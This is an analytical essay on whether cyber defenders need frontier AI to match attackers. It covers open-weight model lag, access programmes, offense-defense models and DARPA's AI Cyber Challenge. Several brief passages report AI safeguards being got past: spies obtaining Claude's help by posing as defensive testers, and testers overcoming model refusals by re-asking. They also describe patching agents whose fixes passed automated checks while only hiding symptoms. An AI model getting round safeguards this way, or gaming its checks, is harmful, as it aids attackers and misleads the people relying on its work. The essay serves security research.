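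Woodward and Rogoyski are more suspicious of the industry. They argue that AI companies have enormous training costs to fund, and that some announcements about the dangers of their models could count as "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", an old term for scaring customers into buying. Security vendors have a similar incentive. Lior Div, who talks of a "cyber AI parity window", is chief executive of 7AI, which sells AI for investigating attacks. These incentives don't make the argument false, and the NCSC, which sells no AI models, also wants rapid adoption. But the claim that defenders need the newest and most expensive model deserves more scrutiny when it comes from the company selling that model.

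### How far open-weight models lag behind

How long the window lasts depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the earlier closed models that performed about equally well.

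On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw or breaking a cipher, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months before. AISI also gave both models the 32-step network attack that Mythos had completed, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time, so it trailed the best models by more than seven months on this attack.

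The open-weight models were also cheap. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker can run a cheap, weaker model many times against many companies, and safeguards won't do much to prevent it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again.

The interval of 4 to 7 months may not hold. AISI says the result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart suggests that they hadn't by July. Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models "by a wide margin" on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The testers gave it 41 known flaws in the part of the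 Chrome browser that runs web code. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. These tests all predate GPT-6 Astra, so the gap could be quite different today.

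An ordinary company that mostly faces criminals with open-weight models could match them with a model several months old. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, says that malicious groups "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm", according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*. She means this as a warning, but it also implies that many defenders can match their attackers without a frontier model. An organisation worried about foreign intelligence services can't count on this, because those services may have better models than any available to the public.

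### Who should get the strongest models

If defenders need frontier models, someone has to decide which defenders get them. Anthropic chose a small group for its programme, Project Glasswing, including large technology companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. The idea is that these companies can fix software that everyone else uses. IAPS reports that Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

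IAPS sees gaps in this plan. The programme appeared to leave out the major makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Rockwell, whose products run power grids and water plants. It was also unclear how much of the money reached open-source maintainers. Mythos cost about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6, so independent researchers were unlikely to pay for it themselves to report bugs.

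OpenAI chose to give more people access and check who they are. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that the Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 and by April was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals verify their identity online, while companies apply through an OpenAI representative. Users in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refused fewer security tasks and could analyse programs without their source code. Later in April, Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that OpenAI was opening the programme to vetted government bodies, from federal agencies to local offices. Baker told CNN that OpenAI shouldn't be the only one deciding who gets access.

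The main objection to wider access is that it also helps attackers. A model that finds flaws for a bank's security team can find the same flaws for a thief, and it's hard to tell from a request who is asking. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the spies who used Claude in the 2025 espionage campaign got its help by presenting their work as defensive testing. Identity checks would make this deception harder, but a verified user could still misuse the answers, and criminals could steal a verified account. OpenAI responds by monitoring trusted users more closely and cutting them off if it detects misuse. It can do this with its own models, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

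Restricting access to a model also holds back some defenders. If open-weight models catch up within 4 to 7 months, keeping a model from the public delays most attackers by about that long, but defenders outside the programme go without it for the same period. The delay could be worthwhile if the companies inside the programme use it to fix widely used software and their customers install the fixes. A water company whose control equipment comes from a manufacturer outside the programme loses more than it gains from the delay.

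### States without their own frontier models

Whole countries can also lose access to AI models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. A way around the models' safety guardrails reportedly prompted the requirement. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July, with tighter guardrails.

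American allies now rely heavily on such models for defence. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month on the company's models. OpenAI also supplies cyber models to the EU's cyber agency and to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine uses them to help protect civilian infrastructure. If defenders need AI as capable as their attackers', an American official could deprive these countries of it by sending a letter.

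Few countries could solve this by training their own frontier models, since the United States and China control about 90% of the necessary computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend guaranteed access to American models, regional cooperation, open-weight models run on domestic computers, and continued investment in basic security. They warn, however, that China could stop its companies from releasing open-weight models. They compare the situation to satellite navigation, where Europe built its own system, Galileo, partly because the United States could deny others access to GPS.

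How well open-weight models would serve as a fallback depends on whether defenders need AI as capable as their attackers'. AISI's July estimate implies that a country that switched to them would be using AI several months behind the best. That may be acceptable unless a defender with weaker AI is bound to lose, in which case the country would be exposed to any attacker with a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the danger "prospective rather than immediate", because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings. The June withdrawal was too short to test whether defenders need equally capable AI.

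Tuncdogan's commentary for RUSI proposes a more direct test, in which British organisations that use commercial AI tools would run domestic ones alongside them and share sanitised results with bodies such as the NCSC and AISI. These bodies could then see which kinds of flaws the weaker tools miss and spend public money where the difference matters most.

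## The case that defenders need capable AI but not equal AI

A defender whose model misses some flaws won't necessarily lose. On the intermediate view, defence needs AI above a certain level on each task, and a defender who has reached that level can make up the remaining gap with other advantages. Even against an intruder with a better model, the manufacturer's security team can read the records of every login, slow down large transfers and unplug a server.

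How capable a defender's AI must be depends on the task. A model that sorts thousands of alerts a day has to be consistent and cheap to run, while one that looks for subtle flaws in an operating system may have to be nearly as capable as the best models available.

### Dividing the work into tasks

Fort's April 2026 post, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, divides AI security work into five tasks. Scanning searches a large body of code, often hundreds of thousands of files, for functions worth examining. Detection identifies what is wrong with one of those functions. Triage separates real flaws from false alarms and estimates how serious each flaw is. Patching repairs a flaw without breaking anything else. Exploit construction turns a flaw into a working attack.

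Stanislav Fort founded AISLE, a company whose AI system finds and fixes vulnerabilities. He argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. He says results depend on the model's intelligence, its speed, how much text it can process per dollar, and how much security expertise has gone into the harness and the organisation using it. Defenders can have a cheap model examine everything, when they may have to guess where to point an expensive one. In his small tests, models that did well on one task often did badly on another, so he thinks no single model is best for all security work.

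Fort concedes that Mythos may be well ahead at building exploits, but defenders need that skill least. They sometimes build an exploit to show that a flaw is urgent, but they mostly find, confirm and fix flaws. A defender with a weaker model may therefore be less far behind in its own work than the overall gap between the models suggests. The lead still helps attackers, who can turn more of the unfixed flaws into working attacks.

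AISLE's system has found over 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, using a range of models. This is decent evidence that defenders can do useful work without the newest model, though it doesn't show how many flaws the system missed, and Fort has a product to sell. Attackers can also build good systems around their models, so this approach favours defenders only if their systems include things that attackers can't easily get.

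### What defenders have

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do, then considered how AI might change each one. He didn't try to settle which arguments were right. Some of the defensive advantages he lists, and a few that other people describe, could make up for defenders having a weaker model.

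Access to source code helps defenders before an attack, while both sides are looking for flaws. The company that makes the manufacturer's login portal can give its AI the portal's code and design documents, while an attacker may have to reverse-engineer the finished program. Lohn expects AI to speed up reverse-engineering, so the advantage will probably shrink. Defenders don't have this advantage with open-source software, because attackers can study the code too, without alerting anyone.

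Developers can also search a new version for flaws as often as they like before any outsider has a copy. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, give the example of SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google's AI found a flaw in it that human reviewers had missed, and the developers fixed it before release. Catching flaws this early may be the best protection against an attacker with a better model, who can't exploit a flaw that never shipped. But it doesn't protect code already in use, and once a version is out, attackers can search it again with each new model.

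After an intruder gets in, the defender's authority to change the system becomes more important. The manufacturer can lock accounts after several wrong passwords, limit how fast data leaves the network, and require a person's approval before anyone deletes or encrypts important files. These measures slow a fast attacker with little inconvenience to the defender. The defender can also connect powerful computers to analyse what is happening, while an intruder has to run a small model on the victim's machines or exchange data with a larger one elsewhere, and either could expose it. Lohn points out that a defender can easily scan a gigabyte of software for flaws, while an intruder would risk detection by scanning it on the spot or sending it out. Defenders might therefore have the stronger AI in some encounters inside their own network even if attackers have the stronger AI overall. This limit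 would matter much less to an intruder that needs only to send short commands and read short replies.

Records of activity help at the same stage. An intruder sees only the machines it has reached, but the defender can compare logins, programs and traffic across the whole network. Security teams often throw much of this data away because they can't read it all, and even a modest model could read more of it. An essay in Lawfare argues that large organisations benefit most because they have more data, which tends to improve AI models. Attackers can learn a network well too. When Rob Joyce ran the hacking team at the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, he said his people took the time to learn a network better than its designers and defenders knew it. Lohn also notes that detection has mathematical limits, so even a better defending AI won't find an intruder whose activity is faint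 enough to stay below them.

Automatic tests make a weaker model's mistakes less harmful during triage. If a model claims that a certain input makes a program overwrite its own memory, the defender can run the program on that input with a tool that detects memory errors, and discard the claim if the tool reports none. *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*, a personal essay, cites Google's Big Sleep, the agent that found the SQLite flaw, as a model that people could trust because such tests and human reviewers checked its claims. Attackers can run the same tests on any software they have a copy of, so both sides benefit about equally at this stage. Defenders gain more later, when they test whether a patch works. Tests don't help with a flaw that the model never suspected, and many flaws, such as a badly written access rule, don't produce a memory error.

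Finally, one defender's discovery can protect everyone, so a weak defender can benefit from a strong one's work. A fix from the portal's maker can protect even customers with no AI, and security companies also share descriptions of new attacks. Attackers who share a method risk revealing it to defenders who watch their forums. Sharing among defenders helps only after someone makes the first discovery, and it protects only those who haven't yet been attacked. It fails where customers don't install fixes, or where the flaw is in hardware and has no easy fix. Using the same software also puts customers at risk, because an attacker who finds the flaw first can use it against all of them.

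### What attackers have

Attackers need only one success to get in. Lohn imagines a strong defending AI that finds and deals with a million possible flaws and methods of attack, and a weak attacking AI that finds only a thousand. If the defender's million are 99% of all that exist, and the attacker's thousand are a random sample of the total, about ten of the attacker's will still work. So even a much better model doesn't remove the attacker's advantage. But that advantage is largest at entry and shrinks during lateral movement, when the attacker moves from system to system inside the network.

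Attackers also lose little from failed attempts while they are still outside a network. An attacker can ask a model for twenty phishing messages and throw away nineteen. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* points out that the attackers could tolerate such errors, while the same errors in a defender's incident report would mislead investigators. Failure does more harm to attackers once they are inside, where one wrong move can set off an alarm, reveal a previously unknown method, and get them expelled.

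Unlike attackers, defenders also have to keep systems running, which matters most when they patch software or respond to an intrusion. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted businesses in many other industries. If the manufacturer's AI wrongly shuts down a production server, it causes the kind of disruption an attacker might want. People also forgive automated systems less readily than they forgive staff, so one such mistake might persuade the manufacturer to switch the AI off. Attackers who want to stay hidden for months do need some reliability, but they can usually abandon one victim and try another.

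### How AI's benefits differ

In the policy brief *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) argues that many defensive tasks, such as adjusting settings, applying standards, updating old code and looking into alerts, aren't difficult individually but are very numerous. Defenders' errors can also do as much damage as an attack, while attackers care less about errors and rely more on finding something new. Lohn thinks AI developers get more credit for impressive new abilities than for consistency, which is the wrong incentive if they want to help defenders.

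This is probably the best argument for the intermediate view. A model that could never discover a new kind of attack could still check ten thousand access rules correctly, and a more inventive model that made more mistakes would be worse at that job. Smaller organisations have the most to gain, because large companies already employ experts to do this work.

Lohn expects defenders to gain more than attackers only if AI can do these tasks reliably and defenders can keep up with the discovery of new flaws and methods. He thinks defenders face the most danger if AI becomes very good at finding new flaws, and he recommends funding provably secure software and patches that don't require a restart. By December 2025 he seemed more worried. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises an article in which he warned that adaptive attackers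 working at large scale could break down defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection against intruders.

### What happens when both sides invest more

If attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws, it isn't obvious who benefits. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, built a simple model of the search for zero-days. A piece of software has N vulnerabilities. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and fixes D. If both draw at random, the attacker can expect to end up with this many zero-days:

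A × (N − D) / N

When attackers and defenders increase their effort equally, attackers benefit at first and defenders later. For example, if software has 100 vulnerabilities and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 zero-days, because the two sides will rarely have found the same ones. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. The number then falls to 9 when each finds 90, and to zero when each finds all 100.

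Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. First, fully covering a weak point must stop attacks there. Second, a defender who invests enough must be able to cover every point. Third, investing less must leave gaps that the attacker can use. Fourth, the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, but have a real chance if it succeeds at even one.

The formula also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that doubling the effort doubles the number of flaws found until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the general pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions. If both sides use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better. New flaws are a bigger problem in practice because a defender has to find them faster than programmers add them.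 Murphy and Stone note that even security fixes can introduce more. The model also covers only a single round, with no time for either side to react.

Defenders may be a long way from finding every vulnerability. Lohn says vulnerabilities probably aren't infinite, but that people have kept finding them at a rate consistent with an endless supply. If most software is still in the early part of the curve, better AI on both sides would help attackers for some time.

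If the attacker finds 95 of the 100 flaws and the defender finds 80, the attacker can expect 19 zero-days. If the defender also finds 95, the attacker can expect about 5. That is a large improvement, but the number falls steadily as the defender finds more flaws, with no sudden drop when the two sides become equal. A defender who finds all 100 is safe from zero-days however good the attacker is. In this model, the capability a defender needs depends on the software and not on the attacker's AI, much as the intermediate view supposes.

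Skill and effort are also interchangeable in the model, so a defender with enough money can make up for a weaker AI by running it more often. CNAS lists the growing cost of running the best AI models among its reasons for thinking frontier AI may help attackers more than defenders. Extra runs also let a defender catch up only if the weaker AI would eventually find every flaw.

### What would refute the intermediate view

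Running a weaker model more times might not make up for its lower capability. A stronger model may find everything the weaker one finds, plus flaws the weaker one would miss however often it ran. Extra runs would then not help the defender, but an equal model would. If researchers showed this for flaws that matter in real attacks, it would seriously weaken the case that defenders can manage with less capable AI when finding flaws. To show it, they would have to give the weaker model the defender's source code and tests, and the stronger model only what an outsider has. Comparing the two models on the same isolated piece of code leaves out the advantages that are supposed to make up for the defender's weaker model.

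For detection and response, researchers could test this view by running the same attack many times against the same network and changing only the defender's model. If a slightly weaker model kept failing where an equal one stopped the attack, even with full records and the power to shut machines down, the defender's other advantages would not be enough. The view would also be wrong if a stronger attacker could routinely trick the weaker AI into ignoring an intrusion or shutting down the wrong machines.

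People who hold the intermediate view should say beforehand what level of AI they consider sufficient and how far behind the attacker's it can be. Otherwise they can explain every defeat by saying the defender's model wasn't capable enough. If the required level rose each time attackers got a better model, defenders would in effect need parity.

The view could also overstate defenders' need for AI. If good barriers and prompt patching kept frontier models out of networks without any defensive AI, defenders might still use AI to save time and money, but they wouldn't need it for security.

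## What competitions between automated systems have shown

A contest lets organisers give several automated systems the same task and count what each one misses, which is rarely possible after a real attack. The largest such contest so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. The entrants were cyber reasoning systems, which find vulnerabilities, and usually patch them, without human help. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Each finalist received $2 million to improve its system before the final, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second.

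The final is mainly relevant to the intermediate view, because the teams could all use the same companies' models but built very different systems around them. It gives much less evidence about how to fight an intruder, since nobody was attacking.

### The task and the scoring

The organisers copied well-known open-source projects, such as the data-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and planted vulnerabilities in them. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a systematic study of the final, that specialists wrote most of the flaws by hand and modelled them on old ones, so that the AI models couldn't just reproduce fixes from their training data. The study draws on the teams' code and the organisers' records. Members of the winning team and of a company that helped run the contest co-wrote it.

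The systems ran for about 143 hours, and no human could intervene. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems had 12 hours to search a whole project in some challenges and 6 hours to examine one recent change in others.

A system earned up to 2 points for submitting an input that made the program crash or misbehave, which proved that a flaw existed. It earned up to 6 for a working patch and up to 1 for correctly judging whether another tool's security alert was genuine. These rewards shrank over time, falling to half at the deadline. A system could also earn up to 7 points for linking the proof, patch and alert that concerned the same flaw, but it lost points if any link was wrong.

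The organisers then multiplied each challenge's score by an accuracy factor, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate:

1 − (1 − r)⁴

A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost none of its score, one that was right half the time lost about 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. The organisers chose this scoring formula to discourage spam while still allowing experiments. Volunteer maintainers would probably be less forgiving if half the reports they received were wrong.

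The organisers tested patches more strictly, running each one against every team's proofs as well as their own. A patch that stopped only one version of a crash would often fail. They also checked patches by hand after the contest, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winning team's patching software.

### How a finalist's system combined fuzzing and language models

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. A fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs, changes them more or less at random, and keeps the changed versions that reach new parts of the code. This takes little effort and no understanding of the program. But random changes almost never produce something like a valid spreadsheet with a malicious link, so the fuzzer may never reach the code that handles such links.

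Language models can read the code and work out what a valid input looks like. In Atlantis, the system built by the winners, Team Atlanta, models wrote short Python scripts that generated sample inputs for the fuzzers. When a fuzzer got stuck at a check in the program, a model tried to write an input that would pass it. Other AI agents picked out suspicious functions and, working backward, looked for inputs that could reach them and trigger the flaw. When an agent failed but came close, a fuzzer could start from its input and sometimes trigger the flaw.

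Once Atlantis had a crashing input as proof of a bug, its patching agents tried to fix it. An agent looked for the cause, wrote a patch, rebuilt the program, and ran the crashing input again along with the project's own tests. If something failed, the agent used the error messages to try again. Atlantis had eight agents with different designs and stopped when one produced a patch that passed.

The Trail of Bits team broke each job into small fixed steps and used AI models only where ordinary tools fell short, while Theori, which came third, let AI agents run most of the process. The fourth-placed team, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, had AI write more than 90% of its system's code.

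*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, by Andrew Carney, who ran the contest for DARPA, is the source for the table's column on the models each team used most. The other columns come from Zhang and colleagues. The spending figures include the cost of cloud computers.

| Team | Score | Most-used models | Patches counted as accurate | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | o4-mini, GPT-4o, o3 | 83.8% | $103,300 |
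| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 79.2% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | o3, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini | 31.7% | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 | 23.3% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.0% | $39,800 |
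| Lacrosse | 9.6 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini | 33.3% | $7,800 |

All these models are much older than Mythos. The list can also mislead because it doesn't show spending. Team Atlanta's three most-used models all came from OpenAI, but about two-thirds of its model spending went to Anthropic.

### What the systems found and fixed

The seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, down from two hours in the semifinal a year earlier.

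These results have been reported with two sets of percentages. Carney's slides from the award ceremony give 77% found and 61% patched, or 54 and 43 out of 70. DARPA's page now gives 86% and 68%, the same counts out of 63. According to an editor's note, the contest's administrator reviewed the figures and concluded that the final had contained 63 planted flaws, not 70. Zhang and colleagues also count 63, in 48 projects. They leave out five more projects that went unscored because the organisers hadn't supplied the small test programs that feed inputs to the code. The seven missing flaws may have been in those projects, but DARPA doesn't say so.

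The corrected figures are the ones to use, but DARPA misdescribes one of them. It says the systems patched 68% of "the vulnerabilities identified", but 68% is the share of all the planted flaws that they patched. They patched about 80% of the flaws they found.

These totals also combine the work of seven systems, and a company would normally run one. Trail of Bits says its own system, which came second, found 28 vulnerabilities.

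The published cost of about $152 needs similar care. Carney's slides define it as the cost of one successful task, which could be a proof, a patch, a correct judgement of an alert or a correct set of links. The teams spent $359,000 in total, so an average of $152 implies about 2,400 successes, but Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions, right and wrong, after leaving out duplicates. DARPA's average therefore probably includes many repeats (Lacrosse's system alone generated over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it crashed). Team Atlanta's own spending is a better guide. It spent about $3,300 for each accurate patch, including the cost of finding the flaw, which is still cheap if the alternative is weeks of an expert's time.

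The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially reported 18 of these, 12 in Java code and 6 in C, and 11 patches, all for the Java flaws. Zhang and colleagues count 25, of which the systems patched 12. Engineers who checked the findings after the contest confirmed 27 issues, according to Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, an account from the non-profit that coordinated reporting to maintainers.

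But not all of the 27 were security problems. Apache POI, a library for reading Microsoft Office files, warns users to expect any kind of error when it processes a document, so its maintainers don't treat an error as a vulnerability. Google's fuzzing service had already found one of the other issues, but nobody had fixed it. Woeste suggests future systems should read a project's documentation before reporting anything, which today's models could probably do well.

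### Reliability mattered more than clever techniques

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits, mostly because its system stayed online. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori did well early in the seven-phase final, but Trail of Bits' system stopped working after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission software. Even Team Atlanta's system was unavailable for one group of Java challenges. Team Atlanta says the contest required "extreme engineering reliability alongside novel approaches".

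Trail of Bits beat Theori to second place because its submissions were more accurate. Theori had more points before penalties, but it lost 16.3 points for its many wrong submissions and finished 8.7 points behind.

Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the planted flaws were by trying simple tools on each one under easy conditions. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63. They also gave two basic coding agents, both running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a working proof of each flaw and asked for a patch. One agent correctly fixed 33 and the other 31. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied such basic techniques reliably throughout the final would have finished in the top three.

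Language models still made a difference. The finalists found 22 planted flaws that ordinary fuzzing had missed, 14 of them in Java, where fuzzing had found only 4 of 23. Reaching some of these flaws required valid compressed or encoded text, which random changes would almost never produce. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system only had to examine a recent change rather than a whole project. This fits the earlier argument that developers are well placed to catch flaws before release, since they always know what has just changed.

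The result gives some support to the view that defenders can manage with less capable models. Trail of Bits avoided expensive reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and still finished ahead of Theori, which relied on o3. But both systems stopped working partway through, so the final doesn't show which approach would have found more flaws over the full 143 hours. The strongest and weakest models in the contest were also released fairly close together, and a gap that small might matter little when systems keep crashing. A larger gap, such as the one between GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra, could matter a great deal.

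The final also did not test whether a defender can make up for a weaker model by running it more often. Five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their budget for language models, so they could have tried much more.

### Patches that passed the tests and were still wrong

Zhang and colleagues tried two basic agents, and many of the agents' patches fixed one problem but were still wrong, like some of the AI-written patches at Cloudflare. Of the patches that passed every automated check, human reviewers rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. A September 2026 summary by Georgia Tech says 38% to 46% of "AI-generated patches" were incorrect, but those figures describe these two agents, not the finalists' systems.

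Some of the wrong patches hid the symptom. When a program was stuck in an endless loop, an agent would limit the number of repeats without fixing the cause. Others damaged the program in ways its tests didn't cover. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Another stopped a crash but introduced a memory leak.

The best finalists did better than the basic agents. About four-fifths of the patches from Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits counted as accurate, and all 11 of Shellphish's did. Shellphish ran a fuzzer on each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, which probably helped. The low figures for Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain come mostly from bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. The organisers also counted redundant patches as inaccurate, so the low figures don't mean that most of those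 two teams' patches would have broken something.

Checking patches properly requires human work. Model time for the two basic agents cost about $340 over the whole experiment, but reviewing their patches by hand took two person-weeks. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and they could do some of the reviewing.

All the systems failed on some of the same flaws. Two in curl required encryption or similar calculations, which the models kept getting wrong. In a PDF library, one flaw made the program hang, which kept the systems from reaching others behind it. Several teams found flaws in Apache POI, but none patched any of the seven planted there.

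### What the contest left out

The AI Cyber Challenge tested defenders on planted flaws that did not change during the search, with no attacker to study the patches for gaps or change methods after a failure. The argument for parity is mainly about opponents who do these things, so the results can neither confirm nor refute it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest could let the systems attack each other's patches.

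The flaws were also easier to recognise than many real ones. Each had to make the program fail visibly when it received the right input. A badly written access rule usually doesn't cause a visible failure, so a system built for this contest would have had trouble noticing one. A few flaws were backdoors that contained the word "flag", and an agent could fix them by deleting the labelled code. The organisers also supplied the source code, a working way to build each program, and test programs to feed it inputs, but companies that buy their software often have none of these.

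Finally, no maintainer had to accept the patches and nobody had to install them. Even without those obstacles, seven systems working for six days left 20 of the 63 planted flaws unpatched.

### What the released systems have found since

DARPA had the finalists publish their systems, and it offered them another $1.4 million for finding and fixing flaws in important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the end of that programme in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and DARPA had paid out $830,000.

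The teams also publish their own counts, which may overlap with DARPA's. FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance* lists 62 vulnerabilities that the fourth-placed team found in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of them and patched 36. Woeste reports that Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects and that 42-b3yond-6ug found 22, more than half of them in Linux and related components. Maintainers have now accepted many of these findings, which partly answers the objection that the contest's flaws were artificial. The counts don't show how many flaws the systems missed, and later models have found many more in some of the same software.

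Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that more than six months after the contest, all seven systems were public but still largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. Atlantis needed more than 20 cloud machines and depended on a cloud setup that the organisers had since shut down. Some teams did release simpler versions, and by August Chin and colleagues had narrowed their claim to "the majority" of the systems. They built software that runs these systems on an ordinary machine and limits how much they spend on models. After moving Atlantis onto it, they found 10 new bugs in 8 projects, three of them serious.

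Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the technology. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some didn't see how the AI would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success with medical devices, but it had to build a new system for them. It usually had only the compiled program, which is harder for AI models to read than source code. A better model would solve only some of these problems.

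### Contests with a live opponent

In DARPA's earlier contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, cyber reasoning systems attacked each other's programs while patching their own. It showed that machines could attack and defend at the same time without people. But the systems worked on compiled programs written for the contest, on a purpose-built operating system, and long before language models could help, so we can't learn much from it about a contest between today's AI models.

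*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches between teams of language-model agents on Hack The Box, a platform where people practise hacking. In each match, two teams received identical Linux machines with vulnerabilities, and each had 15 minutes to defend its own machine and break into the other. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full control of its team's machine, while the attacking agent started with only the other machine's network address. Teams scored points for capturing secret files and for keeping their services running.

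The 23 matches included 46 attempts to attack and 46 to defend. Attackers got into the other team's machine in 13 of their attempts (28.3%), while defenders patched at least one flaw in 25 of theirs (54.3%). The difference was statistically significant and appears to favour defenders.

The defenders' advantage disappears under stricter definitions of success. Only 11 defenders (23.9%) patched a flaw and kept every service running throughout, and only 7 (15.2%) also kept the attacker out. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3% success rate. Defending agents often changed login settings or services that had nothing wrong with them, and took their own machines offline. Of the 11 matches with a winner, only three were decided by captured files.

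Balassone and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that AI favours attackers, and describe the two sides as nearly equal once defenders have to keep services running. The experiment is too small to support this conclusion. With 46 attempts, the attackers' true success rate could be anywhere from 4 percentage points below the rate of complete defence to 30 points above it, so a real advantage for attackers could easily have gone undetected.

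The strictest measure also makes defence look worse than it was. In 33 of the 46 cases, nobody broke into the defender's machine. Most of these defenders still counted as failures because they hadn't patched anything or had interrupted a service. The manufacturer would mind an interruption much less than the theft of its customer records.

Both sides in this study had the same model, and attackers still got in more than a quarter of the time, with only 15 minutes to try. This is modest evidence that matching the attackers' AI isn't enough to keep them out, although the machines were vulnerable by design and a well-run company would start from a better position. The study can't show whether defenders need to match the attackers' AI, because no defender had a weaker model than its attacker.

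The experiment had other weaknesses. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, which didn't always follow the instructions, and had to help the attacking agents when they struggled to control a hacked machine. Some of the authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and they end their summary by urging defenders to adopt open-source tools of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4 is also an old model now. Newer models might break fewer of their own services, but they would probably get into more machines.

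Some work from 2026 uses more capable opponents. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026) describes a simulated company network in which an AI attacker faces a trained autonomous defender. A language model sets the attacker's strategy every 20 steps, and a smaller program that learns by trial and error chooses each action. The experiment tests whether this combination makes a better attacker. Researchers could use the same simulation for the test described earlier, in which only the defender's model changes.

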